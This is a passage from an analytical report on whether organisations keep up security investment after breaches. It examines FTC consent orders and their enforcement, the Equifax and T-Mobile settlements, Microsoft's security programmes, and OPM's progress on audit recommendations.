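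Jensen and Paine argue that the local governments in their study had been underinvesting. They consider it highly implausible that an attack revealed new information about the right level of spending, because bond investors didn't react to the news. This doesn't follow, since an attack can teach a town's managers something about their own network that investors had already assumed. Their better evidence is that IT spending rose mainly where many residents move in and out, which they take as a sign that residents pay little attention to local government. The difference between these places and others is significant only at the 10% level. They also accept that a well-run government might spend more after an attack simply because taxpayers want it to.

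ManageEngine's respondents mostly described neglect. When asked what prevents lasting improvement, 25% named competing business priorities, 23% budgets, 20% fatigue with security, 17% staff shortages and 16% a lack of support from executives. But the published answers don't include the possibility that the work was finished. One in five respondents said competing priorities had contributed to their most recent incident, which is stronger evidence of neglect, although it is still the security leaders' own account.

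Attention that disappears within four months is a bad sign, because few organisations can find out that quickly whether their repairs work.

### Repeat breaches

If organisations let their defences slip, they should suffer more repeat breaches. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many organisations are breached again, largely because the answer depends on what counts as a breach. According to figures cited in *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, a 2022 review, 90% of hospitals and clinics had at least one breach between 2014 and 2016, and 45% had at least five. Choi and Johnson found that only 257 of about 4,800 US hospitals had a breach in almost six years. They used the government's public list, which covers breaches affecting more than 500 people. The review's higher figures presumably include many smaller incidents.

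Large breaches rarely recur quickly. Lee and Choi found no Californian hospital that reported two large breaches in the same year. Over longer periods, repeats are common among large companies. The 355 firms that Rana and colleagues studied averaged 2.6 disclosed breaches each over two decades, though a few firms with many breaches could account for much of that.

Even a precise repeat rate would need to be compared with a baseline. A firm with a constant 5% chance of a breach each year has a 23% chance of at least one in the next five years, whatever happened to it before. If 23% of breached firms had another breach within five years, they would have done no better or worse than that baseline, which is a poor result if they had promised to improve.

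Some firms also keep attracting attackers. In the study of 1,014 incidents that UCCS describes, repeat breaches were more likely at large firms, at firms with many institutional investors, and at firms that spent heavily on research, equipment or advertising. Such firms tend to be better known or to have more worth stealing. They could keep investing heavily in security and still suffer more breaches than a small firm that invests almost nothing.

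Nwankpa and Schooley (2025), in *Understanding the antecedents of repeat data breach incidents for firms*, propose that dependence on outside suppliers and several changes of leadership make a second breach more likely. Their research is at an early stage and gives no rates. The idea fits the company in *Learning from Digital Failures?* that went through three technology chiefs after its breach. It would also explain how a firm could keep paying for security every year and still fail to finish the repairs.

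## Two to twenty years: investment under a legal order

An order from a regulator or court can turn a company's promise of better security into a legal duty. In the US these orders often last twenty years, whereas most security leaders in ManageEngine's survey said their organisations had lost interest within six months. Regulators have caught few companies breaking the orders, but more have probably done so, because the outside assessors meant to notice violations have often checked little beyond the company's own description of its security.

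### How a Federal Trade Commission order works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brings cases against companies that protect personal data badly or mislead customers about how they protect it. Most of these cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated duties for a fixed term, usually twenty years, with penalties for violations. The company must write down and run a security programme, put a named employee in charge of it, and pay for a third-party assessment every two years.

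Equifax agreed to such an order in 2019, two years after its breach. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2019), it must keep up its programme for twenty years and document its security risks and safeguards every year. It must also report future breaches to the FTC, and its board must certify every year that the company is complying.

An order matters mainly because it lets the FTC seek a penalty if a similar failure later violates it. *Equifax Agrees to Pay Up to $700 Million to Resolve 2017 Breach*, an article by the law firm Hunton, reports that the FTC's chairman, Joseph Simons, stressed that the agency had no broad power to fine companies in cases like Equifax's.

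The size of that penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Gray (*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, 2018) gives a maximum of $41,484 per violation, with each day of a continuing failure counted separately. A company that leaves a monitoring tool switched off for 120 days would face a maximum of $41,484 if the court counts one violation, but nearly $5 million if it counts each day. Gray, a lawyer and fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, thinks people overestimate how well these penalties deter violations.

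These rules apply to orders that the FTC issues itself. When a court has issued the order, the FTC has to bring a contempt case, which requires stronger evidence. Penalty cases also have a five-year time limit, and Gray says it is unclear whether it starts when the violation happens or when the FTC learns of it. If it starts with the violation, and a company neglects its security in the second year of an order and repairs it in the third, the FTC can no longer seek a penalty for that lapse by the ninth year.

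### Health, bank, telecoms and state orders

Other US regulators use shorter or more flexible orders. The health department uses corrective action plans to settle cases about medical records, and these usually last two or three years. Its own staff review the organisation's risk analysis and policies, so a hospital gets closer supervision than a company under an FTC order, but for a much shorter time. Hajizada and colleagues found that organisations hit by ransomware were still ahead of their peers two to three years after the attack. A plan of that length may therefore cover only the period in which many organisations would have kept up their investment anyway.

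Bank regulators generally set no end date on their orders. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million over a breach that affected about 100 million people in the US, and ordered it to improve its risk management. The regulator lifted the order two years later. Finishing the repairs ends the order, so a bank has a reason to finish quickly, whereas a company under an FTC order is not released earlier for doing the work well. Bank examiners also keep visiting after an order ends.

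In 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates financial products, required the payments company Dwolla to draw up a plan to fix whatever its auditor found and submit it for approval with the audit report, according to Gray. The FTC's standard assessment did not include this step.

One breach can leave a company with several sets of duties that end in different years, because federal and state authorities can each reach a settlement with it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms companies, settles breach cases with consent decrees that can include a spending commitment, as T-Mobile's did in 2024. State attorneys general negotiate their own settlements, often alongside federal regulators. Equifax agreed to pay $175 million to 48 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau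 (CFPB), and $10 million to New York's financial regulator.

### Four companies that broke their orders

The FTC has accused ChoicePoint, LifeLock, Facebook and Twitter of breaking orders on security or privacy. All four settled:

| Company | Order | Alleged violation began | Years after the order | Settlement | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChoicePoint | 2006 | 2008 | 2 | 2009 | $275,000 |
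| LifeLock | 2010 | 2012 | 2 | 2015 | $100 million |
| Twitter | 2011 | 2013 or 2014 | 2 to 3 | 2022 | $150 million |
| Facebook | 2012 | 2012 | Less than 1 | 2019 | $5 billion |

After its 2005 breach, the data company ChoicePoint paid $15 million to settle the FTC's first case against it and accepted a court order in 2006. In April 2008 it switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases, which held Social Security numbers. According to the FTC, nobody at the company noticed for four months. During that time an intruder searched the database for 30 days and compromised the personal information of 13,750 people.

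ChoicePoint reported the breach to the FTC itself. According to SC Magazine, it denied violating the order and blamed "human error" for the disabled tool. The company had bought the right product and still owned it, so neither a database of installed products nor a security budget would have revealed the problem. An assessment every two years could easily have missed a four-month gap. ChoicePoint paid $20 per person affected, compared with about $92 in the first case.

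The new order treated the lapse as a failure of attention and required ChoicePoint to report to the FTC every two months for two years on how it was protecting the database and certain others. A two-month interval is much better for catching a security tool that someone has switched off.

LifeLock, which sells protection against identity theft, paid $12 million in 2010 to settle charges that it had made deceptive claims about its services (CNNMoney, 2015). The court order required it to protect customers' data better. The FTC later alleged that LifeLock had failed to maintain a comprehensive security programme from at least October 2012 to March 2014, while advertising the same high-level safeguards as a financial institution. LifeLock settled for $100 million, the most the agency had obtained for the violation of an order. One of the four commissioners, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented. According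 to Gray, the argument was that the FTC shouldn't fault a company's security if an outside assessor had approved it.

Twitter's 2011 order followed two breaches, but the company violated it by misusing data, not through another breach. From 2013 it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target adverts. The FTC said that more than 140 million people provided these details between 2014 and 2019, so the $150 million penalty was about $1.07 per person. Facebook's case also concerned what the company did with data and what it told users about it, and the alleged violations began within months of its order.

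Only the ChoicePoint and LifeLock cases therefore provide direct evidence about lapses in security, and the FTC didn't accuse either company of cutting its security budget. Still, all four alleged violations began within about three years, when most of each order's term remained. This may be because effort fades quickly after a settlement, or because later violations haven't come to light yet, since Twitter's took eight or nine years to reach a settlement.

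### How often companies break orders

By its own count, the FTC had brought roughly 90 data security cases by the end of 2023. Four of the companies involved, or about 4%, later settled charges of violating their orders. They were ChoicePoint, LifeLock, Twitter and Upromise. In 2017 the FTC accused Upromise, a college savings service, of violations that included getting assessments that were too narrow. Facebook and Google also violated FTC orders, but this count excludes them because those orders were mainly about privacy.

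Most of the orders still have years to run, so 4% is too low an estimate for a full term. If the 90 orders have been in force for ten years on average, the four violations occurred over 900 company-years, a rate of about 0.44% a year. At that rate, roughly 8.5% of companies would violate an order within twenty years. The ten-year average is a guess, but a reasonable one for cases that began in the early 2000s.

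Even 8.5% counts only the violations that the FTC discovered and pursued. Nobody knows the real share, but if the FTC catches one violation in four, 16 of the 90 companies, or 18%, have broken their orders. ChoicePoint's lapse came to light because an intruder happened to use the database while the tool was off and the company then reported it. A company that makes the same mistake and suffers no breach has little reason to tell anyone.

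A few of the charges may have been wrong, since ChoicePoint disputed the charge against it and settled without admitting a violation. But undetected lapses are probably far more common than mistaken charges, so the true rate is probably higher than the known one. How much higher depends largely on the assessors.

### What outside assessors check

The FTC uses outside assessors because its staff is small and security and privacy problems are hard to see and understand from outside. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments* presents the work of privacy scholar Chris Hoofnagle, who points out that the assessors evaluate whether managers' claims about how they protect data are true. Managers don't usually make claims about problems they have overlooked.

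Gray examined the published versions of the assessments of Google and Facebook and found that both companies had chosen attestations. In an attestation, management makes "assertions" about its programme and selects the criteria, and the assessor then checks the programme against them. Gray says this can become circular, because managers assert that their programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it as reasonable on the basis of that assertion.

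Google's assessment covered seven points, such as whether it had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor only had to find some evidence for each. Hoofnagle asked how a redacted report of 22 pages could account for all of Google's products. The report covered the period in which Google misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, for which it paid $22.5 million in 2012, but the published version doesn't mention this.

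Gray illustrates a stronger test with a security expert's example. An assessor might confirm that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor would try to create an account with a weak one. Another expert compares certification to checking that a company has performed "a high-jump over a bar of their own design".

MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) passed Facebook's privacy controls in three assessments. In the first, in 2013, PwC warned that Facebook had provided little evidence that it checked whether device makers with access to its data were handling it as promised. Facebook responded by changing the standard for the next two assessments. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, PwC appeared to concede to *The New York Times* that companies could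 in effect set the terms of their own evaluation.

Gray's criticism has limits, because the published assessments are heavily redacted and the missing pages may describe more demanding tests. The assessments of Google and Facebook also covered privacy, which is harder to test than security. An assessor can try a weak password, but has no comparable way to find out whether users understood what they had agreed to. LifeLock's case, however, was about security. If Ohlhausen was right that an assessor had approved the company's programme, either the assessor missed serious failures or the FTC was wrong to allege them.

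The FTC has since tightened its orders. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order was too vague to enforce. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), by Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explains that new orders require specific safeguards related to the original failures. These include yearly staff training, access controls, encryption and systems for installing security updates. It is much easier to prove that a company skipped its yearly training than that its programme was not "comprehensive".

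Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces improvements to FTC orders in data security cases* (2020) reports that assessors must now give the FTC documents that support their conclusions, and that the agency decides every two years whether to reapprove each assessor. The FTC required Equifax's assessor to name the evidence behind each conclusion, take its own samples, interview employees and review documents. These rules address much of Gray's criticism, but they don't automatically apply to earlier orders. The company still pays the assessor, and Gray suggests that the FTC should instead hire and direct assessors itself and bill the company.

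Lawfare's *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC* points out that the 2019 orders dropped the word "reasonable", and argues that this puts them at odds with the FTC's legal authority. No security programme stops every attack, so if an order does not limit the duty to reasonable measures, a company that has invested properly could still find it hard to show after a breach that it complied.

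### Equifax's billion-dollar minimum

FTC orders usually require a security programme without setting a budget for it. Equifax's settlement with consumers is unusual because it also set a minimum spend. The *Settlement Agreement* (2019) required the company to spend at least $1 billion on "data security and related technology" over the five years from 1 January 2019.

In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement, Certifying Settlement Class* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found that this commitment ensured adequate funding "long after the case is resolved". That was generous, because the first of the five years had already passed when the court approved the settlement on 13 January 2020, and the minimum applied for just under four more years.

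The required minimum averages $200 million a year, or almost 6% of Equifax's 2019 revenue of about $3.5 billion. The average security budget in the IANS survey was 0.69% of revenue, but the two percentages are not directly comparable, because "related technology" can include much that IANS would not count as security. Equifax was already rebuilding its computer systems and moving them to the cloud. Its *2025 Security Annual Report* calls this work a $3 billion "security and technology transformation". If a third of that programme counted towards the minimum, Equifax could have met the requirement without spending more than it otherwise would have.

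The breach may thus have caused very large excess investment, with the legal minimum causing hardly any of it. The minimum would still have had some value as insurance, because it would have stopped Equifax from abandoning the programme if a new chief executive or a recession had changed its priorities.

The $1 billion was also a five-year total, with no minimum for any single year. A company that spent $250 million in each of the first four years could have spent nothing in the fifth without violating this clause. The agreement separately required enough resources for the security programme to function, but a court would find it much harder to judge whether resources were enough than whether spending had reached $1 billion.

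The *Financial Institution Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2020) describes a smaller minimum that Equifax also accepted. Under this proposed settlement with banks, Equifax would spend at least $25 million over two years on security measures relevant to them. If the same purchases could count towards both minimums, the second required little extra spending.

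Other parts of the consumer settlement address the causes of the breach more directly. The attackers got in through a known software flaw about two months after a repair became available. The settlement required Equifax to start planning the repair of any flaw in the most critical category within 24 hours, and to finish the repair within a week or protect the data another way. Mary Frantz, a cybersecurity expert whom the court quoted, thought the attack would probably have failed if such measures had been in place by 2017.

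These duties end at different times:

| Duty | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spend at least $1 billion | January 2019 | December 2023 |
| Maintain the listed security measures | January 2020 | January 2025 at the earliest |
| Outside assessments under the consumer settlement | January 2020 | About January 2027 |
| Security programme under the FTC order | 2019 | 2039 |

### After the minimum expired

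The headline figures in Equifax's yearly security reports don't include its security budget, so the best available evidence on what happened after 2023 is indirect. Its 2021 and 2023 figures come from Equifax and Equifax's *2023 Security Annual Report*:

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity professionals | 600+ | 400+ | 400+ |
| Simulated attacks to test staff | 370,000+ | 222,000+ | 240,000+ |
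| In-depth reviews of suppliers | 1,000+ | 1,900+ | 2,280+ |

Equifax still reported more than 600 security professionals in 2022, so the fall came in 2023, the last year the minimum applied. If "600+" means 600 to 699 and "400+" means 400 to 499, the number fell by between 17% and 43%.

The fall came before the expiry, so the expiry itself can't have caused it, although Equifax could have reduced spending early if it had already reached $1 billion. Equifax may also have needed fewer security staff, because it merged two of its security teams in 2023 and automated much of their work. By 2025, automated systems were resolving nearly half of the incidents its security centre handled. The company may also have changed whom it counts, since the 2025 report refers to "dedicated" professionals. Equifax gives no reason for the lower figure.

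Other signs are favourable. Equifax reports that its security programme became more mature in both 2023 and 2025, according to an outside research firm it does not name, and that it has beaten every major industry benchmark for six years in a row. It makes these claims in a document meant to impress customers. But supplier reviews kept increasing after 2023 and the number of professionals stayed in the same range, so there is no sign in the figures of a collapse after the minimum ended.

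Equifax's record after 2023 doesn't show how a company behaves once it is free of legal duties, because Equifax was still subject to the FTC order, the consumer settlement's assessments and, until 2025, the listed security measures. We therefore can't use it to calculate a half-life for security investment.

Equifax's assessments also fall under two standards. The consumer settlement allows an attestation, the type of review that Gray criticised, and lets the assessor set the scope "in consultation with Equifax". But the assessor must be independent and accepted by both Equifax and a regulator. Equifax may use one assessment for both the settlement and its regulators, and where the duties conflict, the stricter regulatory duty applies. In practice, the FTC's tougher rules probably determine what the assessor does.

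### T-Mobile's extra $150 million

In 2022 T-Mobile agreed to pay $350 million to settle claims over a 2021 breach, and to spend $150 million on data security and related technology in 2022 and 2023. The $150 million had to be above the company's budgeted baseline, according to Hunton's *T-Mobile to Pay $500 Million to Settle Claims Related to 2021 Breach*.

This is a better design than Equifax's minimum because it requires spending above a baseline, not just a total amount. Its weakness is that the baseline comes from the company's own budget. If a company would have spent $500 million a year without a settlement, it can set its baseline at $425 million, add the required $75 million, and meet the commitment without spending any more than it would have anyway.

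There is no evidence that T-Mobile did this. But Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile US in $500m Pact to Settle Suit Over Cyberattack* (2022) notes that T-Mobile had already included the $150 million in its published financial forecasts. The company may have expected the settlement when it made those forecasts, in which case the settlement would still be the cause of the spending, or it may have planned to spend the money anyway.

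The sum was also modest for a company with revenue of about $80 billion. If T-Mobile spent the average 0.69% of revenue on security, its budget was around $550 million, and $75 million a year would have raised it by about 14%. The average budget in the IANS survey grew by 17% in 2022.

T-Mobile had disclosed numerous breaches since 2018, including one by the extortion group Lapsus$, according to Channel Futures' *T-Mobile to Pay $350 Million Settlement in Data Breach Class-Action Lawsuit*. In January 2023, halfway through the two years of extra spending, it disclosed another that affected about 37 million customer accounts. That breach had begun the previous November, four months after T-Mobile announced the settlement, so it is weak evidence of whether the new spending worked. But it does show that a company can suffer a large breach while meeting a spending commitment.

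The extra spending was due to end in December 2023. In September 2024 T-Mobile settled with the FCC over breaches in 2021, 2022 and 2023, agreeing to pay a $15.75 million penalty and invest the same amount in security over two years. That is about $8 million a year, roughly a tenth of the earlier commitment. The settlement also required specific changes, such as stronger login checks and regular reports to the board from the head of security. T-Mobile may well have kept spending more than either settlement required, but the public commitments don't show whether it did.

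### Security or paperwork

The strongest reason to expect orders to work is that they impose duties every year, whether or not anyone still cares about the breach. A head of security who wants money for an assessment in the eighth year can point to a legal requirement instead of relying on people's worry about the breach. Firms often invest in security to meet compliance duties, so this argument probably helps persuade the people who set budgets. LifeLock's second payment was more than eight times its first, which gives finance directors a reason to take the argument seriously.

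Annual certification by the board may help too. A director who must approve a compliance statement has more reason to ask questions than one who merely sits on a risk committee. This works only if directors can recognise poor answers, and many boards have little expertise in security.

But an order can also produce a lot of paperwork. Ten of the 25 numbered paragraphs in Equifax's list of commitments require a "Governance Process", which the agreement defines as any written policy, standard, procedure or process designed to achieve a control objective. Most of the ten also require Equifax to comply with what it has written, but Equifax writes the policy, and a cautious lawyer would advise leaving out anything the company might fail to do. The paragraphs with deadlines leave much less room for this, because an assessor can use dated records to check whether the company repaired a critical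 flaw within a week.

Companies under an order also have few incentives to admit problems. Gray notes that someone will usually notice stolen data eventually, but a company's misuse of its own data may never come to light, so reporting it only creates trouble. She suggests copying the US sentencing guidelines for organisations, which allow smaller fines for those that have an effective compliance programme and report violations promptly. ChoicePoint reported its own breach and paid a small sum, though the FTC didn't say the two were connected.

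A proper test would compare companies under orders with similar companies that had a breach but no order. The FTC's files could supply both groups. According to a 2016 post by Hoofnagle that Gray cites, the agency closed 70% of its security investigations. Researchers could track security ratings, job advertisements and later breaches at the companies whose cases were closed and at those that accepted orders. The FTC presumably closed the weaker cases, so the groups would differ from the start. Researchers would therefore need difference-in-differences.

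The evidence so far favours orders with specific, dated duties over orders with general ones, mainly because outsiders can check whether specific duties have been met. It doesn't show how much extra investment either kind of order produces.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC continued to issue security orders after the change of administration in January 2025. In May 2025 it finalised an order against GoDaddy, a large web-hosting company, after several breaches between 2019 and 2022. GoDaddy has to run a security programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years. In December 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, which makes software for schools, over a breach that exposed the data of about 10 million students.

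Neither company had to pay the FTC a penalty, which is consistent with the agency's limited power to fine companies for a first failure. The main test of these orders will be how they are enforced if either company violates one. Judging by the earlier cases, a violation could occur within three years, and a settlement could take several more.

The 2006 order required ChoicePoint to get outside assessments until 2026. The requirement stayed in force after the company's sale to Reed Elsevier and through several changes of government.

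Orders can also end early or change. The FTC can reopen an order, including at a company's request, when the law, the facts or the public interest has changed. Gray gives the example of the retailer Sears, which in 2018 won a change to the part of its order about online tracking. In 2023, a judge refused a request by X, formerly Twitter, to end or modify its order.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, about a year after approving it, on the grounds that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The case was about fake reviews, not a breach. But the FTC has the same power over its security orders, so a company's twenty-year duty can end much sooner if the agency's priorities change.

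## Ten years and more: how organisations forget

Most breached organisations are under no legal order to keep up their security, and researchers have rarely followed them for more than five years. Two organisations have unusually long public records. Microsoft promised in 2002 to put security ahead of new features, and a US government review concluded in 2024 that it had drifted from that promise. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, suffered a huge breach in 2015, and federal auditors have reported on its progress almost every year since.

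Neither case is typical. The government investigated Microsoft because attackers had broken in, and a company that keeps a promise for twenty years doesn't prompt an inquiry. The two records can therefore show how a commitment fades, but not how often.

### Microsoft from 2002 to 2023

In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, emailed all employees about an effort called Trustworthy Computing. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had infected large numbers of computers running Microsoft software the year before, so the company was reacting mainly to attacks on its customers, not on its own network. Gates told employees that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". The effort forced Microsoft to halt development of its core software, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*.

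A central group ran the effort. One of its main programmes was the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps that Microsoft's programmers must follow when writing software.

In September 2014 Microsoft closed the group as a separate unit. SecurityWeek reported that some of its staff were among 2,100 people laid off that month, while most of the others moved to the cloud division or the legal department. Scott Charney, who led the group, gave the company's explanation in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014). He wrote that every part of Microsoft had by then taken up security, and that processes designed for boxed software with a three-year release cycle no longer suited cloud services. He argued that moving the specialists closer to the engineers would help Microsoft adapt. Charney had designed the reorganisation himself and denied that it reflected any "loss of focus or diminution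 of commitment". The Security Development Lifecycle remained a central, company-wide programme.

Nine years later, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government stole email from Microsoft's servers. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), they got into accounts at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Secretary's account, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They used a stolen signing key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in.

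Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But in 2021, after a large cloud outage, Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand before it had finished a system to replace them automatically. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, other large cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack.

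The board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It found that a series of Microsoft's decisions had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. After quoting Gates's email, it concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

### The practices that lasted

A security practice can last for many years while the main risks move elsewhere. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle was still running twelve years after Gates's email, a long time by the usual standards of security investment, and it survived the closure of the group that had managed it. But it mainly governs how Microsoft writes software, and the failure involving the old key was in how Microsoft ran a cloud service. Charney had warned in 2014 that the old processes were insufficient for the cloud.

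That doesn't fully excuse the practice, because the flaw that let a consumer key open government accounts was a software error of the kind the Security Development Lifecycle should prevent.

There is little evidence that closing the central group led to the decision to stop replacing keys. The board does not mention the reorganisation in any of the seven reasons it gives for its judgement, and the decision came seven years after the closure. The closure may have mattered indirectly. A separate group can object when a division wants to suspend a security routine, whereas specialists inside the cloud division report to the people who have to keep the cloud running. Nobody has published evidence that people argued in 2021 about whether to stop replacing keys.

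Google is a better comparison. In 2009 a hacking campaign known as Operation Aurora targeted Google and more than two dozen other companies. Security researchers link it to the hackers who later stole Microsoft's key. Google rebuilt its login systems afterwards. It now keeps a record of most of the login tokens it issues, so it can recognise forgeries, and it replaces keys automatically where possible. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that these protections were in place when it reviewed the industry 14 years later.

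This is one of the few documented cases of a response to a breach that lasted more than a decade, although the board relied on what Google told it. The case also shows why comparison groups matter. Amazon and Oracle had also built strong protections, so any careful cloud provider may eventually have done part of what Google did after 2009.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its current security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, after the email theft but before the board published its findings. In January 2024 it disclosed that a different group of hackers, whom the US government links to Russian intelligence, had broken into its senior staff's email and later its source code.

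The programme is very large by Microsoft's account. The April 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. The November edition of *Securing our future* (2025) gives a figure equivalent to 35,000 full-time engineers. Microsoft's July 2026 announcement of the next report gives no staffing figure.

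We can't calculate the extra investment from these numbers, because Microsoft hasn't said how much of this work its engineers would have done anyway. The April figure also covers a fixed 11 months, so it is hard to tell whether the effort had grown by November. Thurrott doubts Microsoft's claim that the programme is the largest security engineering effort in history, because the company did not stop developing its main products as it had in 2002.

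Progress has been real but slow. By July 2026, 32 months after the announcement, Microsoft had reached its target on three objectives, nearly completed three more and made significant progress on twelve, according to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Microsoft also says that its objectives may change over time, so these counts may not cover the same objectives as those in earlier reports.

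Some of the results should last longer than others. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that login checks designed to resist phishing now protect 99.97% of the company's combinations of users and devices. Employees can't easily drift back to passwords if the system no longer accepts them. Microsoft has also removed 1.4 million unused apps, but staff will keep creating and abandoning new ones, so somebody has to keep removing them. Microsoft writes that security foundations last only if they are "continuously validated", which it failed to do with the 2016 key.

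All of these figures come from Microsoft, and its account of the email theft gives some reason to treat them with caution. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It soon found that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board still didn't know how the hackers had stolen the key when it finished its review.

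The initiative is also too new to show whether it will persist. Microsoft's central security group lasted twelve years, and in its third year it would have looked like a complete success.

### The Office of Personnel Management

In 2015 OPM reported that intruders had got into its personnel records on about 4.2 million current and former federal employees, and into background investigation files on 21.5 million people. The background files can include a person's debts, relatives and health. In its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015*, the OPM Office of the Inspector General noted that it had reported critical weaknesses for many years.

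Two other bodies then told OPM what to fix. US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, made 19 recommendations in September 2015. OPM had completed 11 of them by August 2017, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2017). Only two remained open in early 2020, but both were still open a year later.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made another 80 security recommendations to OPM in reports published in 2016 and 2017. GAO's *Information Security* (2018) found that OPM had carried out 51 of them, or 64%, by September 2018. OPM dealt with 21 of the 51 by retiring the computer system concerned. That is a valid way to remove a weakness, but it gives little evidence of whether OPM could secure the systems it kept. Excluding those 21, OPM had carried out 30 of 59 recommendations, or 51%. More than three years after the breach,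 it had not shown that it had reset all its passwords.

OPM promised to finish 25 of the 29 open recommendations by the end of 2018 and three more by September 2019. It refused the remaining one, saying it had other protections in place. At least four of the 28 it had accepted were still open in April 2020. GAO had asked OPM in May 2016 to train everyone with significant security duties and track the training, and OPM had done so only by the spring of 2023. OPM took almost six years, until July 2023, to meet a recommendation to confirm promptly that its repairs worked.

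GAO publishes the share of its recommendations to OPM, on all subjects, that OPM has carried out four years after GAO made them (five years in the latest figure). It doesn't publish a separate yearly rate for security recommendations. The 2018 rate comes from Federal Times, and the others from GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2020) and the letters that followed in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2026. The second column is an estimate, counted back from the date of each figure.

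| Date of figure | Fiscal year of the recommendations | OPM | All agencies | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2018 | 2014 | 38% | 77% | −39 |
| November 2019 | 2015 | 75% | 77% | −2 |
| November 2020 | 2016 | 85% | 77% | +8 |
| November 2022 | 2018 | 46% | 77% | −31 |
| November 2023 | 2019 | 33% | 75% | −42 |
| January 2026 | 2020 | 44% | 77% | −33 |

At first sight, this looks like a temporary spike. OPM dealt with few of the recommendations it received before the breach, most of those from the year of the breach and the year after, and few of the later ones. The other agencies' rate hardly changed, so a general change across government can't explain the pattern.

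However, the subjects of the recommendations also changed. GAO made 66 of its 80 security recommendations in fiscal year 2016, and many were for narrow technical repairs, such as stronger firewall settings. If GAO includes them all in the 85%, they probably account for much of the peak. Many of GAO's other recommendations to OPM concern managing the federal workforce, and some would take years even at a well-run agency. The table is therefore good evidence that OPM worked hard on its post-breach list, but weaker evidence that its effort then collapsed.

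OPM kept making some progress after the peak. In July 2019 GAO recommended a process for assessing cyber risk across the agency. OPM planned to have one by August 2020, then put the project on hold because it had lost resources. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) lists three recommendations that OPM had carried out since May 2024, including one on cyber risk. But GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) still lists 16 open recommendations on cybersecurity and IT management. One is about keeping full event logs, which help an organisation notice an intruder.

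### Drug companies, rockets and floods

Two cases can't establish how quickly organisations forget. Researchers have studied the question more systematically in fields with long public records of failures.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, used NASA's loss of the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 to develop a theory that organisations swing between safety and other goals. They tested it on every company that introduced an approved drug in the US between 1997 and 2004. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in that time, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons (UT Austin News, *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 2016).

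After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on clinical trials. The effect on safety weakened over time. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a company doing equally well at safety and at its other goals.

This is the closest parallel to excess investment fading after a breach, but forgetting isn't the only possible explanation. A regulator may demand extra trials after a drug causes harm, and when the trials end, testing falls even if everyone remembers the error. A company that has lost a profitable drug may also temporarily have less money for research. Eight years is long enough to see caution fade, but NASA's two accidents were 17 years apart, so the data may contain few complete cycles.

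Research on space launches is more encouraging. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's study of organisations that launch spacecraft into orbit, found that an organisation's chance of a successful launch rose more with its past failures than with its past successes. Organisations also kept the knowledge from failures for longer, according to *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010). One likely reason is that people investigate failures more thoroughly. After the Columbia accident, a commission went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

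This is consistent with the study of drug companies, because knowledge from a failure can outlast knowledge from a success and still fade. More seriously, some of the apparent learning may not be real. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the field's standard method, citing Madsen and Desai's study as an example, on simulated data in which nobody learned anything. The method still found strong, statistically significant learning. When the researchers applied a better method to real data on liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

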